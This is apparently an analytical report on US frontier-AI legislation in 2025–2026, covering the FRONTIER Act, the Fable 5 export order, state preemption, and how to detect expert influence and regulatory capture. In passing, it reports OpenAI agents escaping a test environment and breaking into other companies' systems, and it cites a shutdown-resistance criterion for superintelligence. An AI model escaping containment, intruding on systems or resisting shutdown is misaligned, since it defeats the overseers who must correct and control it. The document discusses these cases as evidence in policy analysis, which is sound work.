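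House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That vote is weak evidence of support for frontier rules in particular, because the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on child safety, deepfakes and much else.

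Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. His December 2025 order told the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

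None of these measures can repeal a state law, but political pressure may have worked where legal authority was doubtful. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it.

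The administration's position changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, in April 2026. In early June Trump signed an order creating voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Bullock describes a programme headed by the National Security Agency to evaluate models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the order asks some companies to give the government 30 days with a model before release. Like Britain's voluntary testing, this scores 0 because companies can decline.

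The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, but the outside audits it promises could begin about a year before those in Illinois. Their value depends on what the auditors check.

### The emergency order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, less than two weeks after the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a frontier model in the same class as Mythos. It used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. A company can't easily check the nationality of every chatbot user, so in practice, Bullock explains, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

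A security vulnerability prompted the decision. People disagreed about how serious it was, and Bullock doesn't take a side. He objects that the government seemed surprised, improvised with powers that weren't designed for AI and may not legally have covered it, and gave Anthropic no due process. He calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". His account gives no end date for the restriction.

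The order shows the problem with relying on whatever legal power is available, even though it could be read as evidence that the government can already act quickly when it has to and needs no new law. Export law restricts access by nationality, but a model that can find software vulnerabilities is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. The order restricted access for everyone only because Anthropic had no practical way to comply more narrowly. A company with better identity checks might have kept the model, including its dangerous capability, available to every American.

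The Fable order also gave officials a power that many safety researchers want them to have, but without the testing and reporting they would need to judge when to use it. Bullock expects more improvised decisions like this, mostly by security agencies, until Congress passes a better law.

### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

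The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Companies in each tier have that tier's duties as well as those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
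| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety practices are adequate |

Start-ups face stricter rules under these tiers than under California's SB 53. Every company in the table faces fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its reporting duties, even if it has no revenue. But a start-up with no revenue stays out of the upper two tiers however much it spends, because a company has to meet both financial tests. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but wants either test to be enough for the top tier. He also objects that officials could raise the compute threshold but never lower it as training becomes more efficient.

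The federal bill's incident rules are much better than California's. Companies would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt, whereas SB 53 counts these incidents only if they cause death or injury. The OpenAI agents' escape would probably have been reportable under the federal bill, although the bill doesn't define loss of control.

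The other big improvement is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal minimum could rule out such frameworks.

However, the bill does not clearly require companies' frameworks to meet the minimum requirements. Section 3 requires the Under Secretary to write them, but section 4, which obliges companies to have a framework, lists nine topics and does not mention meeting those requirements. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, assumes that frameworks must conform. Congress should add a sentence to fix this, because a company facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to raise the omission in court.

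### Independent verification organisations

Under the bill, large developers must have a yearly audit similar to the one in Illinois, where an auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own framework. Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough.

An IVO needs a federal licence. To get one, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it will judge a developer. Once hired, it can see the company's systems and unredacted records, and its review covers models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers those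 fixes adequate.

An IVO requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects $200 billion of benefits from a model, and an IVO puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many safety researchers would be appalled by a 1% chance of a disaster that size, particularly because the company would collect much of the benefit while the public would suffer most of the harm. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice removed a similar cost-benefit test from their final text.

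The bill also doesn't clearly require a company to do what an IVO recommends. It allows fines for companies that fail to hire an IVO, share records or respond to a report. But a company that responds by promising weak fixes has arguably complied, even if the IVO then calls them inadequate. Bullock found the same gap in the June draft. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Those rules might close the gap, but the bill places them among the rules for licensing IVOs and doesn't make clear that they would bind developers.

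Supporters and sceptics of the scheme disagree mainly about what competition between IVOs would do. King expects it to reward skill, because no company wants a slow or incompetent assessor, and he relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs rigorous. Bullock warns, in discussing Illinois, that auditors paid by the companies they check will compete to be undemanding. Both effects seem likely, since a developer could want an assessor that is fast, competent and lenient. The scheme therefore depends mainly on the threat of losing a licence to keep IVOs rigorous. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it approved turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so fear of liability would add little pressure.

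### The 72-hour referral and emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model's shortcomings pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Companies have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Secretary isn't required to act on a referral and can also act without one. Smaller developers have no IVO, so the government would have to learn of a danger from their incident reports, the public or its own staff.

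The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but if the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary issues the order first.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A decision is due within 30 days of the request. The order lapses on 15 April at the latest. If the Secretary issues a final order that day, it lasts 90 days, until 14 July, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks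 an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The power is broader than the EU's. It can stop training and purely internal use, and it extends by default to later models that a company trains largely on the restricted model's outputs. It may also apply outside emergencies. The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A powerful model might present such a chance every day, even when no disaster is close. The Secretary could therefore restrict a model early or wait for stronger evidence.

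Congress evidently wanted to prevent another Fable order. The section would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give companies the hearing that Anthropic didn't get. But a president could describe the danger as an ordinary national security concern, argue that the clause didn't apply, and use export controls again.

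### What would happen to state laws

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases.

King describes the clause as overriding new state laws, which suggests that existing ones would stay in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it is aimed at. If the sponsors are right, the clause would override most of the provisions in those three laws. It probably wouldn't override California's whistleblower section, because whistleblower protection isn't one of the three areas.

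The timing is worse, because the bill doesn't delay section 9 but would give large developers a year to publish frameworks and commission their first audit. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, SB 53's framework rules could stop applying that day, and the federal ones wouldn't apply until 1 March 2028. Very large developers would get a further year after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. Companies would still have to publish reports on new models in the meantime, but for a year they might have no legal duty to maintain a framework.

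### The June draft and the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calling this a "generational mistake". More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it.

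Concern about the draft's scope was reasonable, because courts often consider what a state law does in practice as well as what it claims to regulate. Bullock cites a Supreme Court case that struck down a Californian ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on children's use of chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall.

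In November, Trahan outlined another version. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | Bill, July 2026 | Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 |
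|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Displaces those on AI development, for three years | Displaces those in three areas, with no end date | Displaces only weaker ones |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | More incidents covered |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders | No reported change |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report violations of federal law | No protection | No reported change |
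| Responsible office | An expanded federal testing centre with $100 million a year | A new Under Secretary with no budget in the bill | No reported change |

A rule that leaves stronger state laws in force would address the main objection from safety groups, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. For example, a state might give companies 24 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than the federal one, but define incidents more narrowly than the federal law does. A court might then have to treat the deadline and the definition separately.

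Industry and privacy groups were still arguing over federal preemption on 1 December, at a conference in Washington. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that companies needed consistent rules. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies consistency at a higher standard. Fiefia objected to the June draft's three-year limit, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The July bill has no time limit.

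Obernolte hadn't signed on to the rewrite by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the July version is with two House committees. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Who decides on release, and who would run the scheme

Safety groups liked the July bill much more than the draft. King quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, calling the July bill "meaningfully better", and Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock had criticised the draft mainly for its breadth, and the bill's sponsors had since narrowed it.

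ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* supports the power to halt a model but objects that companies would first decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justify the risks of releasing it. Companies have a strong incentive to release. An IVO would review their practices, but the bill doesn't require it to approve each model before launch. Whether licensing would work better depends partly on how much harm a model could do before an emergency order. Such an order would come too late for weights users had already downloaded.

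ARI also criticises the lack of whistleblower protection. Employees, like any member of the public, could report an incident confidentially under the bill, but nothing in it would stop the company from firing them afterwards. The June draft did protect people who reported violations of federal law. Bullock considered even that inadequate because, unlike SB 53, it did not cover reports of dangers that were legal.

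The bill provides very little for the office that would run the scheme. A single line in its definitions creates the post of Under Secretary, to be appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The bill authorises no funding and gives no special power to hire technical experts. Fees from developers would cover only the cost of registration. Yet the office would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and tests for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter. It would also have to review every incident report from a developer.

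The June draft gave this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that already tests models, and authorised $100 million a year for it. Bullock's strongest argument for a federal law is that the federal government can build expertise that states can't afford, but the July bill does little to fund it. He notes that the current Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. The bill would give Lutnick the emergency power and let him choose the Under Secretary.

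### The scores

The scores in the table are for the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July, and the section numbers come from the bill. The bill isn't law. The accord is in effect, but it is a promise and isn't legally binding.

| Demand | FRONTIER Act (bill, not law) | White House accord (not enforceable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment before deployment | 2: 3(b), 4(a)(2)(B)–(D) | 0 |
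| 2. Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2: 3(b), 4(a)(2)(B)–(C) | 0 |
| 3. Third-party audit | 2: 4(c), 5(b) | 1 |
| 4. Safety restrictions on how models are used | 1: 4(d)(1)(F) | 0 |
| 5. Incident reporting | 2: 4(h) | 0 |
| 6. Security of model weights | 2: 3(b), 4(a)(2)(G) | 0 |
| 7. Whistleblower protection | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Coverage of internal use before release | 2: 3(b), 4(a)(2)(D), 5(b) | 0 |
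| 9. Public power to license or halt a model | 2: 8 | 0 |
| 10. Agreed limits on the pace or kind of development | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 1 |

The bill scores 2 on the first, second, sixth and eighth demands, on the assumption that the Under Secretary writes real minimum requirements and that companies must meet them. If either assumption fails, each of those scores falls to 1 and the total falls to 11, the same as Illinois's. Without the two contested demands, the bill scores 13 out of 16, or 9 if either assumption fails.

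The bill scores only 1 on safety restrictions because its nine framework topics mention mitigation in passing and lack a separate item on safeguards like the one in SB 53. The Under Secretary might therefore set no minimum for safeguards. Restoring whistleblower protection, with a right to sue, would add two points. Trahan's proposed audits of self-improvement would leave the tenth score at 0 because they would examine self-improvement without limiting it.

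The accord's score of 1 is generous. The EU's Code of Practice also scored 1 for a voluntary commitment to outside evaluation, but a binding law backs the Code. A company that abandons the accord risks only embarrassment, or perhaps the displeasure of the president, who has promised not to hold the industry back.

### The rival bills

Other proposals in Congress would meet demands that the FRONTIER Act does not meet, or would meet the same demands in a different way. Several of these proposals are outlines or planned bills, and most of the descriptions here come from Crowell & Moring.

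- Tests for dangerous capabilities: Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have a federal standards agency lead a process for testing and verifying models. It would also prohibit software designed to get around safety controls.
- Incident reporting: Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of lost control over agents, failed safeguards and unsafe self-improvement.
- Whistleblower protection: Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law. Bullock calls it the "gold standard" for federal legislation on the subject.
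- Power to halt a model: Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets officials act before the harm.
- Limits on development: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until other safeguards exist.

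The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to what the most worried safety researchers want, but its condition for ending the pause is easier to meet than theirs. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe. The bill's pause would end once a new agency opens, which could happen long before scientists agree.

Much would also depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. Its criteria include whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing AI systems, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July. If a system had to meet every criterion, a developer could release an extremely dangerous one as long as people could still switch it off.

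## Telling expert influence from coincidence

Safety researchers clearly influenced the EU's Code of Practice, and they probably influenced Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They probably had little effect on China's testing rules. The American state laws are harder to judge, because the leading companies were already doing most of what the laws require.

Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

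- Authorship: did researchers write the rule, or advise the people who did?
- Wording: does the text contain phrases or numbers that researchers proposed first?
- Counterfactual: what would the rule probably have said without them?
- Opposition: does the rule include anything that industry fought against?

None of these is reliable alone, but coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation when a match passes several of them.

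### Authorship

Authorship is the easiest test to apply because governments usually publish the names. Several safety researchers drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter, and a group of academics wrote the report that shaped SB 53.

A match between a rule and its drafter's published views is weak evidence of influence, because governments choose their experts. Suppose a minister has already decided to require safety tests and wants an expert to draft the rule. She will probably pick one who supports such tests. The rule will then match that expert's published views, even though any other drafter would have had to require tests too.

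In California, Governor Newsom may have influenced the expert advice that shaped SB 53 by choosing whom to ask. He picked the expert group after vetoing SB 1047, and one of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed that bill. It isn't surprising that the group's report didn't revive the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models.

Authorship is better evidence of influence over details than over aims. The Code's drafters could decide how many days a company has to report an incident, but legislators had already made reporting mandatory. Checking authorship also misses people whose names never appear, such as the staff who brief a legislator.

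### Wording

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that made the case for licensing, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold for potentially dangerous models. Biden's order used the same number three months later, and California, New York and Illinois have since adopted it. The match may reflect the paper's influence, but 10^26 is also a round number a little above the largest training runs of the time. Officials who wanted to cover only the next generation of models could have chosen it independently.

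*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure shared wording. It covers rulemaking by American federal agencies, which normally publish a proposed rule, invite public comment, and must consider the comments before issuing the final version. The researchers collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. They then sampled 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a comment and a provision the agency had changed or added, and had a language model classify each pair.

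| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | The final rule uses specific phrasing from the comment that the proposal lacked | 13.8% |
| Responsive | The final rule addresses the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Topical only | The comment and the rule share a subject, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Opposed | The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

Direct uptake was more common in provisions the agency added after the proposal (26%) than in those it modified (10.8%). A person reviewed 70 cases without seeing the model's labels and confirmed 80% of the 51 that the model had labelled direct uptake. The reviewer also found borrowed language in most of the other 19, so the true share of direct uptake may be higher than 13.8%.

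That figure comes from a sample of only those comments that the researchers' software had already linked to a provision in the final rule. Many comments are never linked to one, so the figure isn't the chance that a comment will change a rule. It also covers federal rulemaking of every kind, from fishing limits to health insurance, rather than AI rules in particular.

Shared wording doesn't mean that the commenter got what they asked for, either. In one of the strongest cases of uptake that Spangher and colleagues list, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a block of restricted airspace. A commenter objected that the military would use it on fewer than 36 days a year, and argued that temporary restrictions would suit other pilots better. The final rule still created the restricted airspace, but limited its use to 36 days a year. The commenter may well have taken that number from the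 original plans.

Being cited is even weaker evidence of influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule didn't change. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court. SB 53's praise for California's expert group is therefore weak evidence on its own, although a legislature has less need than an agency to prove that it listened.

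Many of the changes that commenters obtain are small. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded significantly less often. A count of borrowed phrases will therefore include many minor clarifications.

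The wording test can also miss influence, because an official who finds a researcher's briefing convincing may write the rule in her own words. In the DOCKET sample, this was slightly more common than copying. The test is harder to apply to state laws, because legislators don't have to collect comments or explain how they used them.

### The rule without the researchers

In late 2023, participants in an online discussion about AI risk disagreed over how much of the new AI regulation safety researchers had influenced. One commenter suggested looking at China, where worries about AI catastrophes had less influence than in the West. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before the West's debate about catastrophic risk became prominent. In 2023 it required developers of generative AI to evaluate their training data and test what their models produced. The commenter said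 Western work on model evaluations might have inspired the tests, but thought it more likely that testing is the common-sense way for a government to stop AI misbehaving.

Another participant replied by quoting Chinese papers on AI standards. A 2018 paper called for regulators to assess systems that might threaten human life, and a 2019 paper raised the possibility of algorithms improving themselves. A further reply pointed out that China's testing standard defines misbehaviour very differently from Western safety researchers and doesn't focus on catastrophic risks.

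In China's case, common sense explains the overlap better than expert influence does. Governments already require tests of cars, drugs and aircraft, so officials could have thought of testing AI without safety researchers. The content of China's tests is more revealing than their existence, because they concentrate on political and other prohibited material, which Western safety researchers had not asked for. The older Chinese papers don't rule out some influence from China's own experts, but little of those experts' concern about dangerous or self-improving systems reached the binding rules.

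The same commenter argued that the EU had created its AI Act before many people recognised catastrophic risk. This is true of the original proposal from April 2021, but that proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, after groups such as the Future of Life Institute had campaigned for them. Without safety researchers, the EU would almost certainly still have an AI Act, but it might not have Article 55, which accounts for most of the EU's score on the ten demands. However, ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators may instead have added the duties because millions of people had started using a general-purpose model.

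The commenter saw the clearest influence in Biden's order. Without people worried about catastrophe, the commenter expected, it would have looked more like the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022 and which deals mostly with discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The comparison is a good one because the same administration produced both documents a year apart. The *Blueprint* also recommended testing systems before deployment, so the order's testing provisions are weak evidence of influence. The order's new elements are better evidence, because safety researchers had been urging all of them: a compute threshold, reports on how companies protected their model weights, and a focus on biological weapons and cyberattacks.

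ChatGPT also came out between those two documents. In July 2023, three months before the order, seven companies promised the White House that they would test for such dangers and protect their models' weights. Researchers probably influenced the order, but part of that influence may have come through the companies.

The counterfactual test is limited because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without safety researchers, and any country or year used for comparison also differs in other ways. The test works best on specific clauses, since many people might have thought of testing AI, but far fewer would have thought of asking how a company guards its model weights.

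### Concessions that industry opposed

When researchers and companies both want a policy, its passage into law doesn't show which group influenced lawmakers. A clause that companies opposed is more informative, because someone else's support for it must have outweighed their opposition.

The EU's Code does fairly well on this test, because companies objected to outside evaluation of their models and the final text still requires it more firmly than the first draft did. SB 53 does badly. California's legislators had passed SB 1047 over the industry's objections, so safety advocates evidently had influence there, but SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's release ban and annual audit.

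Industry opposition to a rule doesn't show that researchers pushed for it, because parents, unions, artists, voters and sometimes rival companies also want AI companies to face stricter rules. Companies' public statements are also a poor guide to what they oppose. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

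More importantly, the opposition test misses cases where researchers persuade companies before legislators get involved. Safety researchers helped to develop dangerous-capability evaluations and the idea of a safety framework. Companies adopted both voluntarily, and California then required large developers to publish and follow frameworks. The companies had little reason to object by then, so the test detects no influence, although researchers may have started the whole process.

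The most plausible account of SB 53 is that researchers had considerable influence on its ideas and much less on its strictness.

### When influence becomes capture

People who study regulation have long worried about industry's influence, and their methods apply to researchers' influence too. Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A bad law that companies had nothing to do with therefore isn't capture.

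Some legal scholars would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts what the companies it regulates propose. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a rule that matches one group's preferences is not by itself proof of capture, since the agency may have had its own reasons. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) notes that scholars have substantial difficulty showing that capture exists and how far it goes, and that generations of research have mostly found correlations. The volume containing that chapter, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), argues that people often misdiagnose capture and that governments may be able to prevent it.

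Carpenter's standard is the right one here. Presuming capture from agreement alone would mean concluding that safety researchers had captured the EU's Code and that the AI industry had captured SB 53, without first asking whether either rule was good for the public.

Regulatory capture is still a serious danger in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that encourage it: fast innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise look for experts, many of whom work for the companies those officials are supposed to regulate.

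The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one version of this problem "information capture". Companies can influence an agency without bribes or threats by sending it so much technical material that only well-resourced groups can keep up. The agency then works mostly with the facts and arguments that those groups supplied. For example, a regulator deciding how many tests a new model needs might receive 900 pages of test results from a developer and ten pages of criticism from a university group. The regulator may spend months on the results and an afternoon on the criticism, even if the criticism is right.

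### What companies submit in writing

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in American AI policy. They gathered the comments on 40 dockets, the files in which federal agencies collect responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed very short comments and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

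Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations, and only individuals cited fewer. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of information capture.

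That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. AI companies often publish their technical reports as web pages, so some of the websites that businesses cited may contain the kind of material Wagner had in mind. The study also excluded supplementary attachments. Many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation, so the researchers couldn't test whether any of the evidence changed a rule. Companies also have better ways to reach officials than written comments, including private meetings, congressional hearings and the press.

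Spangher and colleagues found that, across all federal rulemaking, 63% of industry's claims were mainly about costs and other economic effects, and 67% of law firms' claims were mainly about legal authority. Agencies have to take both kinds of argument seriously. Individuals spread their claims over many more subjects. The researchers treat this as confirmation of Wagner's theory, but it shows only that companies and their lawyers know which arguments agencies must answer, not that those arguments succeeded.

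### How AI companies seek influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society about how the AI industry tries to influence American policy. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
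| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information gets out | 9 |
| Status, such as a reputation for technical brilliance | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The flood of documents that Wagner describes came up in only one interview. The interviewees worried more about companies withholding information than about companies supplying too much. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone in government. The staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

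Most interviewees feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none, whereas the best-known theory of capture is that established companies seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Only three interviewees discussed that possibility, and one dismissed it, arguing that a competitor who can afford a billion-dollar training run can afford to comply with regulations. Most didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

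These counts show which channels experts noticed, not how well the channels worked. The interviews also took place before SB 1047, the Code of Practice and every state law on frontier models. A later study produced a similar list from news coverage. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, researchers searched coverage of large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. News articles are a useful record of attempts at influence, but they seldom show whether a law would have been different without those attempts.

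Companies can influence researchers before researchers influence governments. About half the respondents to the 2023 survey of expert opinion worked at AGI labs, and the labs also fund a lot of university research. If the industry has changed what safety researchers ask for, a law could match their advice perfectly and still reflect the industry's interests.

### Safety groups as a special interest

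Researchers and campaign groups also have interests, and some critics think they already have too much influence. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a group called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics complained that the arrangement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that it would help companies linked to the foundation. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic.

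Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear, and blamed it for the wave of state AI bills. Some AI ethics scholars make a different complaint. Yew and Judge, as cited by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

Defenders of the fellowships reply that fellows answer to the offices where they work, and that Congress badly needs people who understand AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that his company had supported SB 53's exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue, which protects start-ups. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to keep small competitors out, but a weaker one to a subtler charge described by one of Wei's interviewees. A large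 company may want the law to require what it already does, because compliance then costs it little while its rivals have to catch up.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that technology companies are the main danger. It notes that in recent decades they have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors, and that many other groups could try to sway a central AI regulator, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI may threaten. Safety groups could also try to sway it. Most of them don't stand to profit from regulation, but some do, such as organisations that audit models, which would gain customers if a law made audits compulsory.

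Replacing "industry" with "any organised interest" would extend Wei and colleagues' definition to safety groups. The complaint then needs evidence that safety groups changed a policy and that the change was bad for the public.

There is some evidence of the first. An outside funder that pays for government staff has access that would alarm many safety researchers if a company had bought it. Wei and colleagues list outside funding of government posts among the industry's channels of influence, and it should count as one no matter who pays. Safety groups also depend heavily on a small number of donors, so many voices that seem independent may share a funder. Tran and colleagues found a similar concentration among commenters. Just 38 organisations produced 55% of the citations in which commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

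Evidence of harm to the public is much weaker. The rules that safety groups have won so far mostly require companies to disclose what they do, report incidents and test their most powerful models. These rules have drawbacks, but nobody has shown that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Whether a ban on superintelligence would be capture depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is as great as the ban's supporters believe, it would be one of the best laws ever passed, but if they are wrong, a small group with wealthy backers would have deprived everyone of enormous benefits.

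The critics of safety groups have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from companies that would benefit from weaker rules.

### Lobbying and campaign money

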